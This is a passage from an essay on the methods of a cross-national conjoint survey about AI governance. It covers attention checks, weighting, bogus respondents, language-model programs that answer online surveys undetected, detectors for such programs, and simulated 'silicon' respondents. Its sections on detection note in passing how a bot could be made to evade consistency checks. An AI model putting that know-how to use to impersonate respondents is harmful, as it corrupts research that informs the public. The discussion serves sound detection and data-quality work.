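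A task can be difficult because there is a lot to read or because it is hard to know what the words would mean in practice. The filler experiments tested only the first kind of difficulty. After the first screen of the AI survey, only the contents of the six cells could change, and they came to at most 18 words, which a practised respondent could read in perhaps five seconds. Working out what international rules on policing would involve takes much longer, and shortening the table wouldn't make it easier.

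### Early and late answers about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg provide some direct evidence on whether answers about AI change during a survey. They randomised the order of the workplace, policing and warfare blocks, so they could compare each preference across the first, second and third blocks while separating the effect of position from that of subject. The table combines their pooled results with the differences they report between positions to show the approximate gap in each block, in percentage points.

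| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.1 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Government over firms | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| International over national | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The preference for safety hardly changed across the blocks, and chance could explain the small differences. The preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second block than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. The preference for international rules grew only in the third block, by 2.8 points. Lundgren and Tallberg ran six of these comparisons, and chance alone would produce differences as large as these three at most about twice in a thousand tries.

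None of the three preferences got clearly weaker as the survey went on, as they would have if respondents had tired, and two got stronger. Nine tasks therefore don't seem to have been too many. In the experiment with presidential candidates, by contrast, effects were largest on the first task. Voters already have a view of the parties, but many people in the AI survey may have had no view about who should write the rules until they had seen the question a few times.

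If the researchers had run only one block of three tasks, they would still have found a preference for safety almost as strong as in the full survey. But respondents would have chosen government over technology firms only about 50.5% of the time when the two were compared directly, and the researchers would have reported that people don't mind which of them writes the rules. The pooled finding that citizens prefer government depends on most of the answers coming from people who had already completed at least one block. A shorter survey would probably find a weaker preference for government because of its length alone.

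People gained both practice and information from block to block. Before each block, they read a new introduction and answered questions about how AI might affect them personally. By the third block they had read about job losses, surveillance and arms races, and some may have decided that companies shouldn't be left to handle these problems. Or, with practice, they may have settled their view on safety and begun to notice the other rows.

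Lundgren and Tallberg could test this with their existing data, because each block contained three tasks. If practice was the cause, the preference for government should grow from one task to the next within the first block. If the introductions were the cause, the preference should stay flat within each block and jump when a new one begins. This matters because a preference that appears with practice may have existed all along, while one that appears after reading about risks is closer to an informed opinion and would depend on which risks the researchers chose to mention.

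The length of the whole questionnaire may also matter, since older research found that people answer questions near the end of a long questionnaire faster and more uniformly. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no link between political ideology and preferences, but fatigue probably isn't the reason. They asked about AI's risks and international cooperation before the choice tasks, and about ideology afterwards, when people had already given nine choices and eighteen ratings. Careless answers to the ideology questions would hide a real link. But the questions about trust in government came even later, and people with more trust still showed a stronger preference for government rules.

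### Which proposal comes first

Respondents favoured the first-listed proposal in 55.8% of their choices, which would have been a serious problem if the researchers had always listed the proposals in the same order. Lundgren and Tallberg describe a bias of this size as common in paired designs.

Safety won about 61% of its direct contests with innovation. If being listed first adds 5.8 points to a proposal's chances and being listed second subtracts 5.8, safety won about 67% of contests when it came first and 55% when it came second. Random ordering makes the two cases equally common, so they average to 61%. With a fixed order, the researchers would have found a safety gap of either 19 points or 6, depending on which aim they put first. On the closer question of who writes the rules, a fixed order could have changed the winner, because government's share would have been about 58% if always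 listed first and 47% if always listed second. An ordinary poll that reads two options to everyone in the same order doesn't average out this effect.

Randomising the order of the proposals protects the direction of the result better than its size. If 12% of choices went to the first proposal whatever it contained, those choices would not reflect views on AI, and they would shrink every gap by about 12%. Half of them would go against the person's preference, giving an error rate of about 6%, a large part of the 11% to 18% that the usual range of IRRs implies. But the bias could also come from people who were nearly indifferent and let the order decide, and "error" would be too strong a word for their choices.

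### What extra tasks buy

Researchers add tasks mainly because a tenth choice from someone already taking the survey costs much less than a first choice from someone new. It is also worth less, because one person's answers resemble each other. If the answers to different tasks correlate at $r$, then $T$ tasks from one person give as much information as

$$\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\,r}$$

single answers from different people. The margins of error that Lundgren and Tallberg report for Germany, the US and China, where the survey weights make little difference, imply that $r$ is about 0.085 for the safety gap. Three tasks per person are then worth about 2.6 separate respondents, nine tasks about 5.4, and thirty tasks about 8.7. Going from nine tasks to thirty would make the margin of error only about a fifth narrower, and no number of tasks could make one person worth more than about twelve.

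This precision doesn't undo the shrinkage that slips cause, and extra tasks don't make people more likely to give the same answer when a task is repeated. Jenke and King varied the number of warm-up tasks and the number of tasks between a choice and its repeat, and neither materially affected instability.

The best use of an additional task is therefore probably to repeat an earlier one. Adding a tenth comparison would have narrowed Lundgren and Tallberg's margins of error by about 3%. Repeating the first one instead would have shown, to within about a percentage point, how often their 14,239 respondents choose the same option twice (the IRR). They could then have estimated how much slips had shrunk all three of their gaps.

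## Do attention checks improve the results?

Repeating a task lets researchers estimate how often respondents make mistakes overall, but it doesn't let them identify the careless ones, because half of those who click at random will give the same answer twice. Researchers and panel companies therefore also use attention checks, which are questions or timings meant to identify people who aren't reading. Researchers can drop those people or compare their answers with everyone else's.

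### What each kind of check catches

An *instructed response item* is a survey question that includes the answer people should give. In an easy version, an instruction to choose "somewhat agree" appears in a list of ordinary statements, which catches anyone who clicks down a column without reading. In harder versions, the instruction is buried in a paragraph before a normal-looking question, which also catches people who skim.

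A factual question about a passage tests whether people understood what they just read. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) proposes giving respondents a short passage on a different topic before the experiment and then asking about it. This is closer to what respondents do in a conjoint task than ticking a box when told to. But the question also measures reading ability and memory, and someone guessing among five answers has a one-in-five chance of being right.

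Speed limits flag people who answer faster than they could have read the question. They don't require an extra question, but the right limit depends on the task. Jenke and King found that a six-second minimum worked for their conjoint questions, but that might be too strict for the short tables in the AI survey. A speed limit also misses people who are torn between two options. In the kidney study, slower answers tended to depart from a person's usual choice.

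Repeated or contradictory items can reveal conflicting answers. The Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, asks people whether they support 10% more police and, in the same set of questions, whether they support 10% fewer. In 2020, 5% supported both, and in 2022, 6% did, even though the polling company YouGov had already removed respondents who rushed, skipped too many questions or gave the same answer throughout. Everyone else's answers to contradictory items still measure their real opinions. However, someone who answers both questions at random will support both only a quarter of the time, so the check misses most random clickers.

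The failure rate depends mainly on the check. Jenke and King tested six common checks and found pass rates from about 30% to nearly 100%. The polling firm Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* says no failure rate can be called correct in advance, because hard checks flag good respondents and easy ones let bad respondents through.

### Radio and TikTok

Lundgren and Tallberg used a hard instructed item. After four opening questions and before any choice tasks, respondents read a paragraph about where people get their news, followed by a question about their most important news sources. The paragraph's fourth sentence contained an instruction to ignore that question and tick only radio and TikTok.

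The attention check had eleven boxes to choose from, so hardly anyone could pass it by luck. But a person willing to answer properly could easily fail it by skipping to the question and listing their real news sources. That person might still read the choice tasks well, because those tasks put a few words in a table instead of hiding them in a paragraph.

Of the 14,239 respondents, 8,631 (61%) passed. When Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the analysis with only these people, the preferences were slightly stronger but otherwise much the same. They concluded that inattention adds noise but no systematic bias.

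The small change also says something about the 39% who failed. Let $g$ be the safety gap among people who passed, and let $q$ be the share of the others who clicked at random. If the rest of those who failed have the same preferences as those who passed, then

$$\text{observed gap} = 0.61\,g + 0.39\,(1-q)\,g$$

The table solves this for the observed gap of 12.5 points.

| Share of failers who clicked at random | Safety gap among those who passed | Safety gap among those who failed |
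|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A quarter | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Half | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| All | 20.6 | 0 |

If everyone who failed had answered at random, the gap would have risen to about 20 points among those who passed, which is too large a rise to call "slightly more pronounced". A rise of about a point fits much better with a quarter of those who failed answering at random. So most people who failed seem to have expressed a preference, or at least reacted to the word "safety" in the same way as everyone else.

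Pass rates also varied between countries, from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa. The last column of the next table is based on the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone who failed answered at random.

| Country | Passed the check | Safety gap, everyone | Safety gap among those who passed, if all others were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 72% | 14.2 | 20 |
| China | 69% | 1.3 | 2 |
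| UK | 62% | 22.2 | 36 |
| Germany | 60% | 21.0 | 35 |
| Brazil | 59% | 9.3 | 16 |
| US | 57% | 16.8 | 30 |
| India | 47% | 3.0 | 6 |

The countries stay in the same order even on this assumption. India's gap would double but still be far below Brazil's, so the people who failed the checks can't account for most of the difference between India and the other countries. (The Indian figure is rough because the pass rates are unweighted and some Indian respondents count for 17 people.) China had the second-highest pass rate and the smallest gap, which is more evidence that careless answers don't explain its weak preference for safety.

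Lundgren and Tallberg could use their existing data to learn more about the respondents who failed the attention check. Respondents as a whole tended to pick the first-listed proposal. If those who failed picked it much more often than those who passed, they were probably paying less attention to the choice tasks too. If both groups picked it equally often, the check mostly measured who reads long paragraphs.

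### What exclusion buys and what it costs

The basic argument for attention checks is that careless answers dilute real effects, so a study that finds no effect might have found one if more people had read the question. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances made this argument in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), which Lundgren and Tallberg cite as their reason for including a check.

An attention check is useful for this purpose only if it separates people who read the questions from people who don't. Morning Consult tested several checks by running a well-known Tversky and Kahneman experiment and comparing the effect among people who passed each check with the effect among people who failed it. If a check is good, the effect should be clearly larger among those who passed. By that standard, the radio and TikTok question doesn't look very good, although nobody knows how large the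 safety gap should be.

Exclusion also shrinks the sample, and dropping 39% of respondents widens every margin of error by about 28% ($1/\sqrt{0.61} \approx 1.28$). The safety gap would have to grow by the same proportion, to 16 points, before the smaller sample gave clearer evidence of it than the full one. By the formula above, the gap would grow that much only if more than half of those who failed the checks had clicked at random. So exclusion probably made this survey's results less precise overall.

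The more serious problem is that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the sample. Rettig and Blom (2024) report that attention varies with age, gender, education, panel experience and device. They would rather shorten the questions so that more kinds of people read them properly.

Weighting can't easily correct for removing people who fail, because they tend to come from groups that panels already have too few of. In the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, people who never contradicted themselves had an average weight of 0.98, compared with 1.38 for those who contradicted themselves on both policing and abortion. The British part of the AI survey included only about 60 people with the lowest level of education, and they already had very large weights. Fewer than 40 would remain if they passed the check at the same rate as other Britons, and even fewer if they found a long instruction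 harder than graduates did.

This also complicates the earlier calculation, because elite respondents leaned less towards safety than others. If the check removed mostly less-educated people, their loss would have reduced the safety gap, while removing noise would have increased it. The small net change could therefore be the result of two larger changes that partly offset each other, and more of those who failed may have been clicking at random than the table suggests.

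Checks are most useful for small groups. A few careless people barely change an average over 60,000 respondents, but some of them will tick the wrong box about themselves and end up in a small group where they make up a large share. In the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, 839 people said they were transgender, and 29% of them contradicted themselves at least once, three times the rate in the full sample. Excluding them increased Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in the group's reported 2020 votes from 59 points to 69. An AI survey could misreport the views of small groups, such as software engineers or migrants, in the same way.

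### Why the check should come first

Some researchers check attention after the experiment by asking people to recall what they saw. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that dropping people who fail such a check can seriously bias the results.

Suppose researchers want to know whether reading about an AI accident makes people favour safety. They give 1,000 people an article about an accident and another 1,000 an article about gardening, but neither article actually has any effect. Half of each group already worries about AI and chooses safety 80% of the time, while the other half chooses it 50% of the time, so both groups average 65%.

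The researchers then ask what the article was about and drop everyone who answers incorrectly. If 90% of the worried people remember the accident but only 50% of the others do, the remaining readers of the accident article choose safety 69% of the time. If worried and unworried people remember the gardening article equally well, the gardening group stays at 65%. The researchers would then report a four-percentage-point effect even though the accident article didn't change anyone's mind.

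People's prior beliefs can also affect their answers to recall questions. In an experiment by Varaine, cited by Jenke and King, people read an invented news story about an economy that was either in decline or in good health. When asked which the story had described, they partly reported what they already thought of the economy. Dropping those who answered incorrectly therefore left a group whose earlier beliefs matched their story, which made a probably false hypothesis look true. Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone and show how to calculate the range in which the effect among attentive people must lie.

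In a conjoint survey, each task is a small experiment, so a check between tasks or a timer on them has the same weakness. People may take longer over a pair of proposals that combines a popular aim with an unpopular rule-writer. Deleting fast answers would then remove some pairs more often than others. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this by putting their check before the first task. Jenke and King recommend timing people on a few practice questions instead of the real tasks, which works because people who rush one question tend to rush the others.

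*Being Careful with Conjoints* (2024) is more recent and looks at conjoint surveys in particular. It repeated published conjoint experiments with large national samples and offers a simple strategy based on attention measured beforehand. It also proposes "conjoint attention checks", which measure whether people paid attention to the profiles. These could identify people who read instructions carefully but skim the tables, which the radio and TikTok question would miss. But if such a check comes after people have seen the proposals, researchers need to make sure that passing doesn't depend on which proposals people saw.

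People can also read one row and ignore another. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* points out that an attribute can have a small AMCE because people weighed it and were nearly indifferent, or because some of them never considered it. Its test checks whether respondents considered the attribute at all, without classifying them as good or bad respondents. The test would suit the second attribute in the AI survey, where government had only a small overall advantage over companies. Chinese respondents clearly preferred government, so they at least must have been reading that row.

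### Do trick questions backfire?

Attention checks might make people's answers worse. Jenke and King, drawing on work by Hauser and Schwarz, argue that ordinary surveys rely on cooperation, in which each side assumes that the other is being straightforward. A trick question breaks that assumption. People may then skim each new question for another trap and, if they find none, spend even less time on it than before.

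Jenke and King found no sign that attention checks improve the results. They gave checks to a random part of their sample, and these people changed their conjoint answers about as often as the others. They suggest that checks have become so common that respondents now expect them even in surveys without any. That could be true, but then leaving checks out of one survey would no longer help much.

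Passing a check doesn't make someone consistent either. The 77% agreement in Clayton and colleagues' replications came from people who had already passed one. In an earlier survey by the same team, with a week between the two answers, 81% of answers matched among people who passed and 69% among people who failed. The difference was real enough to matter there, but in another of their surveys the people who failed were slightly more consistent than those who passed. (AI programs can pass many checks too, so a pass doesn't even prove that a person was reading.)

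### Asking people what is on their mind

Jenke and King want researchers to filter respondents on preoccupation instead of using attention checks to exclude people. They measure preoccupation with a question about worries over work, health, money or family, with four possible answers from "very" to "not at all". In five surveys with 926 respondents in total, 34% said they were very or fairly preoccupied.

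Several findings support asking people how preoccupied they are. The more preoccupied people were, the more often they changed their conjoint answers, and very preoccupied people spent nearly five seconds less on each task than people with nothing on their mind. Only 6% changed their answer to the preoccupation question when it was repeated at the end of the survey. Attention check results were about as unstable as ordinary survey answers, so they don't measure much about the person.

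Memory may explain some of that stability, though. People are much more likely to remember what they said about their own worries than which of two similar tables they picked. In at least one of the surveys, only about five conjoint questions came between the first time a question was asked and the second.

Filtering would also improve the results only slightly. Across Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of all respondents changed their answer, compared with 21% of those who weren't preoccupied at all. By the formula for swapping errors, the estimated effect would be 73% of the true effect in the whole sample and 76% in the group that wasn't preoccupied. Keeping only that group would therefore raise a safety gap of 12.5 points to about 13, and researchers would have to discard more than a third of their respondents.

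Discarding people who fail attention checks is a particular problem for surveys on AI governance. Somebody who fears losing their job to AI may well be preoccupied with work and money, and the AI survey found that people who expect AI to harm them choose safety more often. Excluding them would remove some of the people with most at stake, and could make the measured preference for safety weaker. Jenke and King accept that filtering changes the population a result describes. They advise researchers to say so, or to compensate by imputing the lost group's answers or recruiting more people like them.

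Asking about work and money just before a survey on AI might also make people think of job losses and push them towards safety. Jenke and King found that their question had no measurable effect on how often people changed their answers. But that test wouldn't detect a push that affected the first answer and the repeat equally, and they make the same argument about loaded wording. Researchers running an AI survey could check for this by asking the question before the choice tasks for a random half of respondents and after them for the other half. It makes more sense to use answers to the work and money question to describe how stability varies than to decide whose opinion counts.

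### A defensible procedure

Researchers should put every check before the first choice task and decide in advance what counts as failing. A reasonable set might be an easy instructed item, a harder one, a factual question about a short passage unrelated to AI, and the time spent on a practice task. Several checks are better than one because they misclassify different respondents, but respondents shouldn't have to pass them all. If three checks each wrongly fail 10% of careful readers, independently of one another, requiring respondents to pass all three would exclude 27% of careful readers.

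It is better to count how many checks each person passed and report the results for each number. If the safety gap grows steadily with the number passed, careless answers are shrinking it. If the gap barely changes, excluding people who failed checks will make little difference. It would be more worrying if the gap changed direction, because random clicking can't cause that, and the researchers would need to find out how the groups differ. Repeating a task also helps test the checks, since people who pass checks that measure attention should be more likely to give the same answer twice.

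The main estimate should normally include everyone except people who are clearly not taking part, such as those who fail every check. Researchers should also report the estimate for people who passed most of the checks, with the weights recalculated for the smaller sample. Lundgren and Tallberg did much of this with a single check and published the pass rate for each country. They could also publish it by age, education, income and how risky people thought AI was. They asked about risk before the check, so they can already see whether the people who failed were more or less worried about AI than those who passed.

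## Who is answering, and are they all people?

Attention checks can only sort the people who start a survey. If some kinds of people never join an online panel, every sample will lack them, and a second survey will repeat the first one's error. Suppose that 30% of the population would never join a panel and that these people choose safety over innovation 70% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. The true figure is 63%, but the survey will keep producing 60%, whether it has 2,000 respondents or 200,000. The error depends on the missing share $m$ and on how different the missing people are:

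$$\bar{Y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{everyone}} = m\,(\bar{Y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{missing}})$$

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents chose safety in about 61% of the direct comparisons that included it. If the survey missed 30% of people, those people would have to choose safety less than a quarter of the time to turn that majority into a minority, which is hard to believe. Respondents chose government over technology firms only 52% to 53% of the time, and that lead would disappear if the missing people chose government 44% of the time.

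### A few people who count for many

Weighting is supposed to repair such gaps, but it needs someone to give the weight to. Suppose that half of a country's adults have little schooling, but only five of a survey's 100 respondents do. Each of the five then gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 95 gets about 0.53. If one of the five changes their answer, the result moves by 10 percentage points. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

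$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{5\times 10^2 + 95\times 0.526^2} \approx 19$$

So the 100 interviews give about as much precision as 19 equally weighted ones. When the weights average 1, the formula simplifies to $n/(1+s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. Lundgren and Tallberg publish $s$ for each country, and the last column below is calculated from it.

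| Country | Respondents | Low education | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,010 | 11.9% | 1.46 | about 1,960 |
| China | 2,036 | 14.6% | 2.05 | about 1,930 |
| US | 2,012 | 7.3% | 1.89 | about 1,910 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.7% | 4.16 | about 1,180 |
| UK | 2,029 | 3.0% | 16.37 | about 440 |
| India | 2,060 | 5.2% | 17.36 | about 310 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 3.8% | 16.35 | about 310 |

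The published figures also imply that the least-educated respondents carry at most 35% of the total weight in the UK results, 49% in South Africa and 58% in India. The Indian group has only about 107 people, all of whom signed up for online surveys and completed a long questionnaire about AI. Weighting assumes that they answer as other Indians with little schooling would, and the survey can't test that assumption.

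Without the weights, three results become statistically significant: the preference for safety in China and in India, and the Indian preference for government over firms. Lundgren and Tallberg see this as a sign that their weighted results are cautious, but removing the weights has a different effect in each country. The Chinese weights are all fairly close to 1, so removing them only slightly changed a borderline result. In India, removing them changes which population the result describes, because about 58% of respondents had high education. The unweighted Indian result is more precise but covers a narrower group. It supports saying that educated Indians who take online surveys mildly prefer safety, but not that Indians in general do.

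The mix of countries may also explain part of the difference between elite respondents and the rest. India and China made up 29% of the sample, but if education and income are unrelated within each country, the published shares imply that these two countries supplied around 60% of the people who were both highly educated and well paid. They also have the smallest safety gaps. The country mix alone could therefore produce very roughly 5 to 7 points of the 8.5-point difference over safety when all seven countries are pooled. It would produce only about one point of the 8.6-point difference over government, so that finding looks more reliable. Comparing elites with other people within each country would remove the effect of the country mix.

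### People who will say yes to anything

Opt-in panels also attract people who want the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully, whom pollsters call bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing them. The sample was 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace, surveyed just after the 2024 presidential election.

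The first method used four trap questions, and 18% of respondents failed at least one. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. The second method was a commercial prescreening service, which flagged nearly half the sample. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

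| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Matching to the voter file made the data worse because it mostly removed real people who didn't want to give a stranger their address. Only 3% of those who refused to share it were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

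The bottom row shows the biggest problem with judging a poll by its headline result. Trump won by about two points, and the unscreened sample came closest to that margin. Mercer's explanation is that the panel's genuine members leaned towards Harris, while bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Cleaning the data removed the bogus answers but left the lean towards Harris.

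Bogus respondents can make polls that ask for agreement overstate support for AI regulation, and make conjoint tasks understate the preference for safety. If 60% of genuine respondents agree that AI needs stricter rules and 18% of the sample says yes to everything, the measured support will be 67%. In a conjoint task, respondents choose between two proposals, so they can't simply say yes. If the same 18% chose at random, a true 15-point gap in favour of safety would shrink to about 12.3 points. The conjoint result assumes that bogus respondents aren't drawn to the word "safety" or "innovation", which nobody has shown.

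Mercer's 18% doesn't apply to Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, because Dynata's panels differ from marketplaces. In 2020, Pew Research Center found that only 4% to 7% of respondents in several opt-in sources were bogus. Still, the proposal listed first in the AI survey had an advantage of nearly 12 points, larger than the average in Mercer's unscreened sample. Indecision could explain some of that advantage.

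Results for young people deserve the most suspicion, since bogus respondents often claim to be under 30. WPXI, an American television station, reports that an opt-in poll found 48% of young adults wanted abortion to be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, while two surveys with random samples put opposition at 26% and 27%. In another opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents could also produce a finding that young people are unusually relaxed or alarmed about AI.

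### What random selection buys

Courtney Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that fraud pays much less in a probability-based panel than in opt-in surveys. Someone with five fake opt-in accounts who completes 200 one-dollar surveys a day on each could earn $30,000 a month. Pew chooses home addresses at random and writes to them by post, so nobody can apply to join or open a second account. Its members take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a member who let a chatbot answer would make about $22 a month at most.

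Not everyone who is randomly selected takes part. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the panel members invited to the survey answered it, but the response rate was 3% after counting people who ignored the original letter or later left the panel. Those who remain could differ from the rest of the country in their attitude to technology, just as volunteers could. The advantages are that the researchers know which list they started from and that people who dislike online forms can answer by phone.

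Kennedy accepts that the two kinds of poll may give similar results on what all adults think about a topic. They differ more on young adults and on rare views or behaviour. By that standard, an opt-in panel can correctly find a broad American preference for safety, but it can't reliably measure the size of that preference among, for example, young Americans who expect to lose their jobs. Asking both kinds of sample about the same AI trade-offs in the same week would be a much better test than applying this general rule.

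In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. About 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. The respondents were practised survey-takers in the US, the UK and Canada. We would need the rate among all adults in those countries in the same month to show that the respondents' use was unusual.

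Suppose weekly AI users make up 63% of a panel even after weighting but only 40% of the population. If their safety gap is 10 points smaller than other people's, the survey will understate the gap by 2.3 points. This bias may affect Lundgren and Tallberg's safety result less, since their better-informed respondents differed from the rest over government rules but not over safety. But answering three factual questions correctly isn't the same as using a chatbot every day, and the survey would have been more useful if it had also asked about chatbot use.

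### Can software take the survey?

In November 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about a program that uses a language model to answer surveys by itself. The program gave coherent answers and got past the usual quality checks. In the abstract, Westwood calls the danger "severe, potentially existential" and says researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human (reprinted in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

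Few critics dispute that such a program can work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the debate treats three different things as one: a person who asks a chatbot for help, a program that completes a survey after someone hands it the link, and a program that lives undetected in a managed panel for months. They argue that Westwood showed the second, while the third would also have to build a believable account history. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. PNAS rejected their letter. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the distinction wrong.

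Some early evidence of bots in real data has turned out to be weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of odd response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual timing doesn't imply a bot. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this about their own data but still argued that online studies are at risk.

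Direct measurements from 2026 disagree widely on how often programs answer online surveys. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected programs in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on each of the other platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of online participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, as did 2.4% of people tested in person.

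Both ranges may be inaccurate. A bored person at home will probably fail more tests than a volunteer in the same room as the researcher, so 2.4% may be too low an allowance for human failures, which would overstate the share of bots. Gordon and colleagues may have understated it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they recruited people with high approval ratings and used a detector that Prolific had built and hadn't opened to outsiders. The detector did sort all 249 of its trial surveys correctly. The detected responses were also poor, whereas real chatbots beat people on nearly every quality measure, so most of what turned up on Mechanical Turk was probably old-fashioned scripts.

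Instead of using such detectors, Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the cases. This is the best evidence that the rate is low, but it covers only one well-run platform and one chatbot, and three-quarters of the users also used another AI service more than once a month.

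About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional detector doesn't examine. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had visibly forbidden AI. Keeping a survey short doesn't seem to protect it much either. In a small experiment on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that length and explicit requests not to use AI had less effect than other measures it tested.

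If AI gives 1% of the answers, it does little harm to an average even in the worst case. Copies of one model may all lean the same way, so they can widen a gap as well as shrink it, whereas people who click at random only shrink it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's design, a program that chose safety every time would show a gap of 57 points. If it made up 1% of the sample and people's own gap were 12.5, the measured gap would be 12.9. At 16%, the share on Mechanical Turk, the measured gap would be almost 20, or about 1 if the program always chose innovation. The choice of platform therefore matters a great deal. It also affects the quality of human answers, and Gordon and colleagues found that differences in that quality between types of platform did several times more damage than AI did. Panels that recruit their own members did best and marketplaces did worst.

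These numbers will soon be out of date. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing text detectors do little better than chance against programs that imitate a whole respondent. The programs still left behavioural traces, and combining several of these traces caught more of the programs.

### When consistency is a bad sign

Jenke and King checked their own samples for bots. They had the AI model Claude simulate 1,500 respondents who matched their human ones on age, race, education, income, party, past vote and other details, then asked both groups the same questions more than once. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the human ones, who changed theirs as often as people in human samples have since 1948. They therefore concluded that severe contamination by bots was unlikely.

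Simulated respondents can make a survey look more reliable while making its data worse. Suppose that 77% of people repeat their choice in a conjoint task, and that simulated respondents who always repeat theirs make up a fifth of the sample. The survey's intra-respondent reliability (IRR) rises to about 82%, which a researcher could mistake for a sign of better data. A correction for swapping errors based on that figure would be too small for the people in the sample.

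Average stability near 77% is limited evidence that respondents are attentive people, because a mix of random clickers and simulated respondents who never change their answers could also produce it. Jenke and King's result is stronger because stability varied with the difficulty of their eleven questions. Random clicking would have lowered stability on the easy questions, and simulated respondents would have raised it on the hard ones.

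So a researcher running an AI survey should repeat both an easy question and a hard trade-off, and be concerned if the answers to both are equally stable. This check can reveal a problem in the sample as a whole, but not which respondents are responsible. If people have a 77% chance of repeating their answer on each task, about 27% would do so on all five of five repeated tasks ($0.77^5$), and they shouldn't be excluded for it. Someone who knows about the test could also program a bot to give some inconsistent answers.

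### Should governments ask simulated citizens?

Panel operators are trying to keep AI-generated answers out of their surveys, but some companies now sell them. These companies describe a person to a language model, ask it how that person would answer, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. This practice, called *silicon sampling*, is cheaper and faster than interviewing people.

AI simulation of respondents works best on questions that pollsters already ask often, where it is least needed. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, ran four experiments for the survey firm Verasight. The simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, giving the models more information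 about each person sometimes made them less accurate. Verasight makes its money from surveying people, so it has an interest in this result. But Kennedy describes similar problems in the wider research, including some of Pew's own: AI estimates reduce groups to stereotypes, are less accurate for Republican views than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

AI governance is closer to the second kind of question. With an error of 12.8 points, safety's 61% could be anything from a slight majority for innovation to nearly three-quarters for safety. Even the 2.1-point error would nearly wipe out government's lead over firms. A simulation would have particular trouble detecting changes in opinion after the model's training data ends, and events could change opinion about AI quickly. Because simulated citizens are cheap, a researcher could use a hundred thousand of them and get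 a tiny margin of error around a wrong estimate, and only a survey of real people would reveal the mistake.

Another objection would remain even if the models were more accurate. One disputed question is whether technology firms should write their own rules, and a firm's own model would be answering it for the public. Kennedy argues that polls exist to give people a voice, and predicting people's answers correctly is not the same as asking them.

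*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) examines a more modest use of language models, which is testing a questionnaire before people see it. In a conjoint survey on AI governance, a model could be used to find self-contradictory proposals or ambiguous wording. It would be a poor guide to which trade-offs people find hard, because its answers stay nearly constant on questions where people waver.

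## Do the answers survive changes in wording, information and stakes?

An attentive person who gives the same answer every week may still answer differently when the question changes. For example, someone might favor safety only until the question mentions its cost, and repeating the original question wouldn't reveal that.

### Naming the price

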